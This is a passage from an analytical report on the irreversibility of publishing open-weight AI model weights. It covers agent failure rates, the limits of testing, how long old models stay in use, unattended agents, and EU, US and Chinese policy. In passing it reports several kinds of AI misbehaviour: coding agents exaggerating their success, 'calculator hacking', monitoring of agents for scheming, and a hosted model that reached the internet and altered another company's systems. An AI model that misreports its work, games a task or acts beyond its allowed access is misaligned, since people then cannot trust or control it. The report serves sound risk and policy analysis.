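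A possible failure therefore becomes certain only if total use keeps growing without limit, and the fact that nobody can recall the weights doesn't guarantee that growth. A small group of permanent users would be enough, but the wait could be very long. If 1,000 agents ran forever, they would have one failure every thousand years on average.

These totals also cover only one model. People who stop using it will probably switch to another, which will have its own failures. Retiring the model reduces the total number of failures only if the replacement fails less often.

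### What testing can rule out

No developer could confirm by ordinary testing that its agent was as reliable as the one in the example. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on the rule of three, a standard statistical result. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This works well for common failures, since about 300 clean results can rule out a rate of 1%. But a clean result on AdvBench, a safety test with 520 prompts, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.57%.

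To show that an agent fails less than once per million agent-years, a developer would need about three million agent-years without a failure. With 100,000 agents running, that would take thirty years.

OpenAI has unusually extensive evidence about its own agents. SecurityBrief reports that it monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. It found about 1,000 cases that set off moderate alerts and none at the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If there were ten million independent runs and the monitor missed nothing, the rate of the most severe failures was probably below three in ten million runs. At ten runs a day, that limit would still allow about 1,100 such failures per million agent-years, compared with one in the example.

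Tests are often not independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that thirty attempts at one task can't simply count as thirty independent trials. It also warns that a reported failure rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't report the number of trials or how it rounded the result.

Testers can instead keep testing until new kinds of failure become rare enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop, based on the failures seen so far. But without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee in advance that a given number of tests will be enough, because there might always be many rare failures that no test has yet produced.

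### How long people keep using old models

The worked example depends heavily on how quickly use declines. Researchers have several partial measures of this, and by most of them, interest in a model fades within a few years.

In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models through the scientific papers that used them. A model's use typically rose and then fell, peaking after about four years for models released in 2019 and about a year and a half for those released in 2023. Lifespan, defined as the time a model's use stayed above half its peak, shrank by 23% with each later year of release. Whether a model's weights were open made little difference. The study missed papers that used a model without citing it, and its lifespan estimates left out models whose use was still rising.

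Hosted traffic can move even faster. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, Meta's Llama models fell from 37.4% of open-model traffic in January 2025 to zero by August, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). The data covered only the ten most-used open models each month, so some people may still have been using Llama.

Individual users leave quickly too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) followed accounts that tried a model for the first time and found that only 4.8% were still using it in the twelfth week if it was open-weight, and 5.4% if it was closed. However, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that some groups of early users stayed with a model much longer than later users did. These early users could account for much of a model's use in later years.

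Old models look more durable on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand found that Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives, which are models adapted from existing ones. By May 2026, one version of Mistral 7B had 58.7 million downloads and the smallest Llama 2 model had 31.2 million, which put both among the ten most downloaded models of their size.

Download totals are a poor measure of current use because they never fall. Automated systems may download the same model repeatedly, while a company can download it once and run it on thousands of machines. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that the public counts are less precise than Hugging Face's internal ones, which remove duplicates.

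Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machine, and some users leave it open to anyone on the internet, often by accident. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned for such servers every day for a year from February 2025 and found an average of 13,254 online. Llama 3 and Mistral appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. On an average day, about 1,400 servers listed the standard version of Llama 3 and 1,700 listed Mistral's. The scans could not show whether anybody was using these models, and they missed servers behind firewalls, which may be better run.

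By contrast, providers often retire hosted models soon after release, which ends all official access to them. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,575 papers on language processing that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34% of these papers relied on at least one model version that its provider had shut down.

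On this evidence, a rapid decline in use is more realistic than twenty years of steady use, though a minority of users may keep an old model long after most have stopped. Nobody has twenty years of data. Even GPT-2 is only seven years old, and people have been running capable agents for a much shorter time.

### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

The formulas assume that agents fail independently, but copies of a model share the same weights, so an unusual situation that makes one agent fail may make many others fail at the same time. If the failures in the twenty-year example always came in groups of 100, the expected number of failures would still be 2, but the expected number of groups would be 0.02. The chance of any failure would drop from 86% to about 2%. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to this pattern, since about 700 agents took part.

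A failure can also stop being rare once people know what triggers it. With public weights, anyone who learns of the trigger can use it deliberately, and the developer can't correct every copy.

The estimated failure rate may be wrong because agents behave differently in testing and in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to reduce this problem at OpenAI by having a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and counting how often it misbehaved. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. But they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating called calculator hacking, and the actual rate was 35.2. If the failure rate in the worked example were underestimated by the same factor, the two-year chance of a failure would be 98% instead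 of 18%.

Failure rates can also vary with who uses an agent and for what. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that coding agents seriously exaggerated their success in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection, but in only 0.1% of its authors' own sessions. An open-weight model that stays in use for years will probably be used in settings its developer never considered.

People may also give old weights new tools. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power on each answer. Somebody could apply later techniques to a model released today. The resulting agent might make fewer mistakes, but each mistake might do more damage.

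Modified copies can have a large effect even if few people use them. If 1% of the agents in the example ran a version that failed a hundred times as often, the expected number of failures would roughly double.

Fixes may reach few of the copies already running. Xu and colleagues looked at servers running versions of Ollama with any of five known security flaws. For each flaw, no more than 2.9% of the affected servers had upgraded by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The flaws were in the Ollama program, not in the models, but the finding suggests that old copies go offline more often than they get repaired.

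Better defences reduce the expected number of harmful failures. Suppose the chance that a failure does serious harm halves every five years, as companies get better at detecting and containing failures. Over twenty years of steady use, the expected number of harmful failures would then be 0.68 instead of 2, and the chance of at least one would be 49%. The five-year figure is invented, and Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

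### How many unattended agents are running at once

An agent that nobody supervises is a particular concern, because it may go on failing without anyone noticing. The number of such agents depends on how often new ones appear and how long each one lasts. Once the number has settled to a steady level:

agents running = new agents per year × average lifetime in years

If ten agents a year lose their operators and each keeps running for about five weeks (0.1 years), an average of one is running at any time. If each lasts two years, the average is twenty. Halving their lifetime reduces the number as much as halving the rate at which new ones appear.

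Publishing weights can increase both quantities, since anyone can start an agent and no provider can cut off its access to the model. If no agent ever stopped, the number running would grow by ten a year without limit. The formula also fails if agents copy themselves successfully, because the number of new ones then depends on how many are already running.

The exposed Ollama servers illustrate the formula. On an average day, 775 internet addresses appeared and 761 disappeared, so the total was fairly stable. Dividing the 13,254 addresses online by 775 arrivals a day gives an average stay of about 17 days. This counts an address that left and came back as a new arrival.

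Most addresses lasted much less time than the average. Half of them appeared on no more than five days in the year, while about a tenth appeared on 90 days or more. That tenth accounted for at least 40% of all sightings. If unattended agents followed a similar pattern, most could disappear within days, but a substantial number would still be running at any time. Reducing that number would mean finding the few that last for months.

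Twenty unattended agents would add almost nothing to the risk in the worked example. At one serious failure per million agent-years, together they would have one every 50,000 years on average. They would become a serious concern only if there were far more of them or if they failed much more often than supervised agents. A higher failure rate is plausible, since no one is there to correct small mistakes before they become large ones, but the effect has not been measured.

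### Measurements and guesses

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use, so a tenfold error in either produces a tenfold error in the result. The failure rate is harder to estimate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but calculating a rate also requires a count of all the agents that were running, and some incidents never become public.

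| Quantity | What researchers know |
|---|---|
| Serious failures per agent-year | A guess, though monitoring gives a rough upper limit for OpenAI's internal coding agents |
| Agents running on a given set of public weights | Unknown, since Xu and colleagues counted exposed servers and not agents |
| Decline in a model's use | Measured over a few years for scientific papers and some hosted traffic |
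| Share of users who install fixes | Measured for exposed Ollama servers, but not for model weights |
| Failure rates of modified copies | Mostly unknown in real use |
| New unattended agents per year, and how long they last | Guesses |
| How quickly defences reduce the harm from failures | A guess |

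## What laws and policy proposals make of the argument

Lawmakers have written rules without most of these numbers. The European Union, the United States and China have each considered whether to treat publishing weights differently from hosting a model. None has banned open-weight models, and irreversibility plays a smaller part in their rules than in the debate among researchers.

### The European Union's AI Act

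Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has required developers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements. The licence has to let anyone use, change and share the model, so a licence that shuts out some commercial users does not qualify.

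Models with "systemic risk" get no such exemption. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Training compute is a crude guide to danger. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of H100 chip time. Even if every chip had made 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly its rated maximum at a common level of precision, the total would have been about 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations. The model was one of the best American open-weight models of 2025, yet it probably fell below the threshold.

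Lawmakers did use the irreversibility argument in the Act's preamble, to justify requiring early notice. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The preamble says this information is especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. The Act does not set a higher safety standard for open weights, and a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to publish them.

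The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that was due to begin in August 2026. The provider of a hosted model could comply by switching it off in Europe, but an order to the developer of an open-weight model would not affect copies already downloaded.

People who alter a model are mostly exempt from these duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, they normally count as its developer only if altering it took more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less than that.

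### American policy from 2024 to the bills of 2026

In 2024, California's legislature had to deal with the irreversibility of releasing weights when it considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Supporters of open weights objected that developers could not shut down copies on other people's machines, and the final text covered only copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

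In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained. Officials judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. They also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have loosened the controls on closed models. The government withdrew the rule two days before it would have taken effect (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). By August 2026 nothing had replaced it.

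In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration firmly favoured open models. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models and told federal agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, partly in the hope that American ones would become a global standard.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it amounts to licensing, because the government used export controls against Anthropic the same month.

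The US government's AI risk review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. If so, the administration has exempted the models that most need review, since they are the hardest to correct after release.

MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model. A testing company's mistake let the model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this in August 2026, when it was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is no reason to test the new version less.

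The debate that summer over banning Chinese models was mostly about trade. American officials accused Chinese developers of copying US models by distillation (training one model on another's answers). MacCarthy describes the proposed restrictions as retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP." Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls this a trade argument, and it would apply equally to a hosted Chinese model trained the same way.

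Congress had three main proposals before it in early December 2026, none of them law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
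- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

For open weights, when a regulator can block a model matters more than whether it can. A regulator that acted only after a danger appeared would be no better placed than the European Commission. Schiff's approval requirement would come early enough to keep weights private, and evaluators inside a company might warn of a danger in time. Both measures also make sense for hosted models.

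Liability is harder to apply to open weights. A developer that stayed liable for every agent strangers ran on its weights could be liable for as long as copies existed, and few companies might then be willing to publish a capable model. But ending liability at publication would let developers avoid it by publishing.

### China's talks and draft export controls

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. By July the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. Cheung and Wang add that officials discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national-security offence.

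The Chinese government also had reasons not to restrict open weights. US export controls limit China's supply of chips, and publishing models lets programmers around the world help improve them. Cheung and Wang point out that permanence is part of the appeal. Chinese ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no foreign provider can cut off their access.

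Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, offers another explanation. The best Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, so American developers will probably encounter new dangers first, and Chinese officials may expect that lag to give them enough warning to block a release.

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including techniques for finding software flaws and for generating malicious code. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains how the draft separates using a model from possessing it. Suppose a foreign bank wants to use a restricted Chinese model:

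- If the bank sends requests to the developer's servers, the controls do not apply.
- If the developer runs the model abroad on its own cloud, it may qualify for an automatic licence.
- If the developer installs the model on the bank's machines, the government can restrict the transfer.
- If the developer publishes the weights for everyone, it may again qualify for an automatic licence.

China's draft export controls would not cover technology that is already public. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the criteria for large models include training with 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion weights, or ranking in the global top ten on certain assessments. A new model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would meet the criterion for size. The draft would ban some exports outright. According to Global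 Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned exports include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work.

The consultation ended on November 15. Until a revised list takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers, including licences for overseas use. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases by October 22, according to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month, so the new system has not ended open releases of frontier models.

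The draft fits the irreversibility argument in one respect, because it controls the transfer of a copy more strictly than access to a service. The ministries also say they want to prevent loss of control and the improper spread of technology. But a government that only wanted to sell access to valuable technology without giving it away would make the same distinction. And if open releases receive automatic licences, they could face less scrutiny than an installation at a single bank, even though they are the hardest transfers to reverse.

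### Testing before release

Most of the cautious proposals include mandatory tests. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants the same tests for Chinese models as for any others, a position close to Amodei's. Mandatory tests appeal because officials can judge a model by its abilities without first deciding whether openness is good or bad. The tests would be worthwhile even if developers could recall weights, but irreversibility is a reason to run them before release and to demand clearer results.

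A common objection is that testing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy answers that users can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is a fair defence of requiring safeguards, but a test of the original model still doesn't show how altered copies would behave. To learn that, testers would have to fine-tune the model for harm themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

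Tests also need consequences, which the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 lacked.

### Tiers of openness

Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a tiered system that would leave most models largely unrestricted, at a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May 2026. As Cheung and Wang describe it, developers would only have to register basic open-source technology, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed or be opened only within strict limits. Another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, would ban the publication of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

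Huang's test shows how hard it is to define a tier. Read literally, it would cover many ordinary models that defenders use, because almost any model that is good at programming can find some software flaws. A test of marginal risk would be narrower.

Irreversibility matters more for tiers than for testing. Officials who put a safe model in too strict a tier can move it down later, but they can't move a dangerous model up once people have copies. A model in the right tier may also need a stricter one later if somebody gives it better tools. Officials should therefore be more willing to choose too strict a tier than too loose a one, but they also need to review the strict tier regularly, or the weights of models put there as a temporary precaution will stay secret permanently.

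### Who has to prove that a model is dangerous

American law may require the government to justify in court any block on releasing weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. These might resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove its case there. The export rules in *Bernstein* failed partly because they lacked such protections.

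A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This high standard would make it difficult for officials to suppress a model out of vague fear or as a favour to its competitors.

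It also works against the irreversibility argument. In the earlier two-period example, waiting was better than releasing once the chance of harm exceeded about 7.1%. If the chance were 40%, releasing now would be worth −40 and waiting would be worth 6, but a court that required the government to show that harm was more likely than not would still allow the release. Requiring the danger to be imminent would rule out restrictions in even more cases.

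Lawmakers could, for example, let a regulator delay a release for 30 days on reasonable grounds while it ran tests, but require strong evidence to block it for longer. The short delay would capture some option value, and a firm deadline with quick court review would make it easier to defend under *Freedman*. But the delay would not stop a danger that takes longer than 30 days to find.

Some of these protections would remain even if the developer were foreign. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad. If weights count as speech, an American who wanted to download a Chinese model might invoke the same right. Otherwise, the government would have much more freedom to restrict such downloads.

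### Export controls at chosen points

Once a developer makes weights public, it has no list of recipients that an export licence could cover. Just Security published an article arguing that controls on open models would require developers to check users' identities, which would end open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

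Governments can restrict access to chips, though this only limits the use of models too large to run on home computers. They can also require a license to transfer weights that have not yet been published, as the Biden administration briefly planned to do for closed models. This would delay foreign rivals unless a company in another country published an equivalent model.

Chip controls are meant to make open-weights releases less dangerous, but they can also encourage them, because the shortage of chips is one of China's reasons for supporting open weights. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to published models.

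### Duties on hosts and users

MacCarthy would ban models that fail their assessments and enforce the ban against sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. Critics reply that bad actors would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the objection that only outlaws will have guns if governments ban them, and expects a ban to push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users won't go. He sees offshore hosts as the main gap and suggests closing it through an agreement with China, using access to the American market as leverage.

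MacCarthy overstates how much attackers depend on hosting companies, at least for small models. But for a model that needs a data centre, a legal duty on hosts could be more effective than anything a government asked of the developer after release.

Regulating cloud companies is one of the few measures that could stop an agent already running on downloaded weights. A law could require these companies to identify customers who rent many chips, investigate credible complaints and shut down an agent that nobody takes responsibility for. This would not stop an agent running on a privately owned computer, and a host that inspected every customer's work would threaten the privacy that draws many people to open weights.

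The law can also hold whoever starts an agent responsible for it. According to Yablonskaya (2026), *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to AI software, in which harm alone doesn't make a provider liable. The court's commentary adds that more autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. That makes sense while a provider supervises the agent. But the person running an agent on downloaded weights has more control over it than the developer does, so a duty to supervise it and keep a working off switch would have to fall on that person. The duty would be hard to enforce if that person had disappeared.

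| Rule or proposal | Does the case for it rest on irreversibility? | Would it reach an agent running on downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | No, except for the emphasis on early notice | No, they apply to the model's developer |
| EU order to withdraw a model | No, and irreversibility limits its effect | Not through the developer |
| US voluntary review | No | No |
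| US ban on Chinese models | No, mainly on trade and intellectual property | Only if the operator obeys or a host enforces the ban |
| Power to block a model under the US bills | No, but for open weights the block has to come before release | No, if the weights are already public |
| China's draft export controls | Partly | No, if the weights are already public |
| Mandatory testing | No, though it strengthens the case | No, but it may reveal the flaw before release |
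| Tiers of openness | Largely | No |
| Export controls on chips | No | Only by making hardware harder to get |
| Duties on hosts | No, though they matter more because of it | Yes, if the agent uses a rented machine within the law's reach |
| Duties on users | No | Yes, if the authorities can find the operator |
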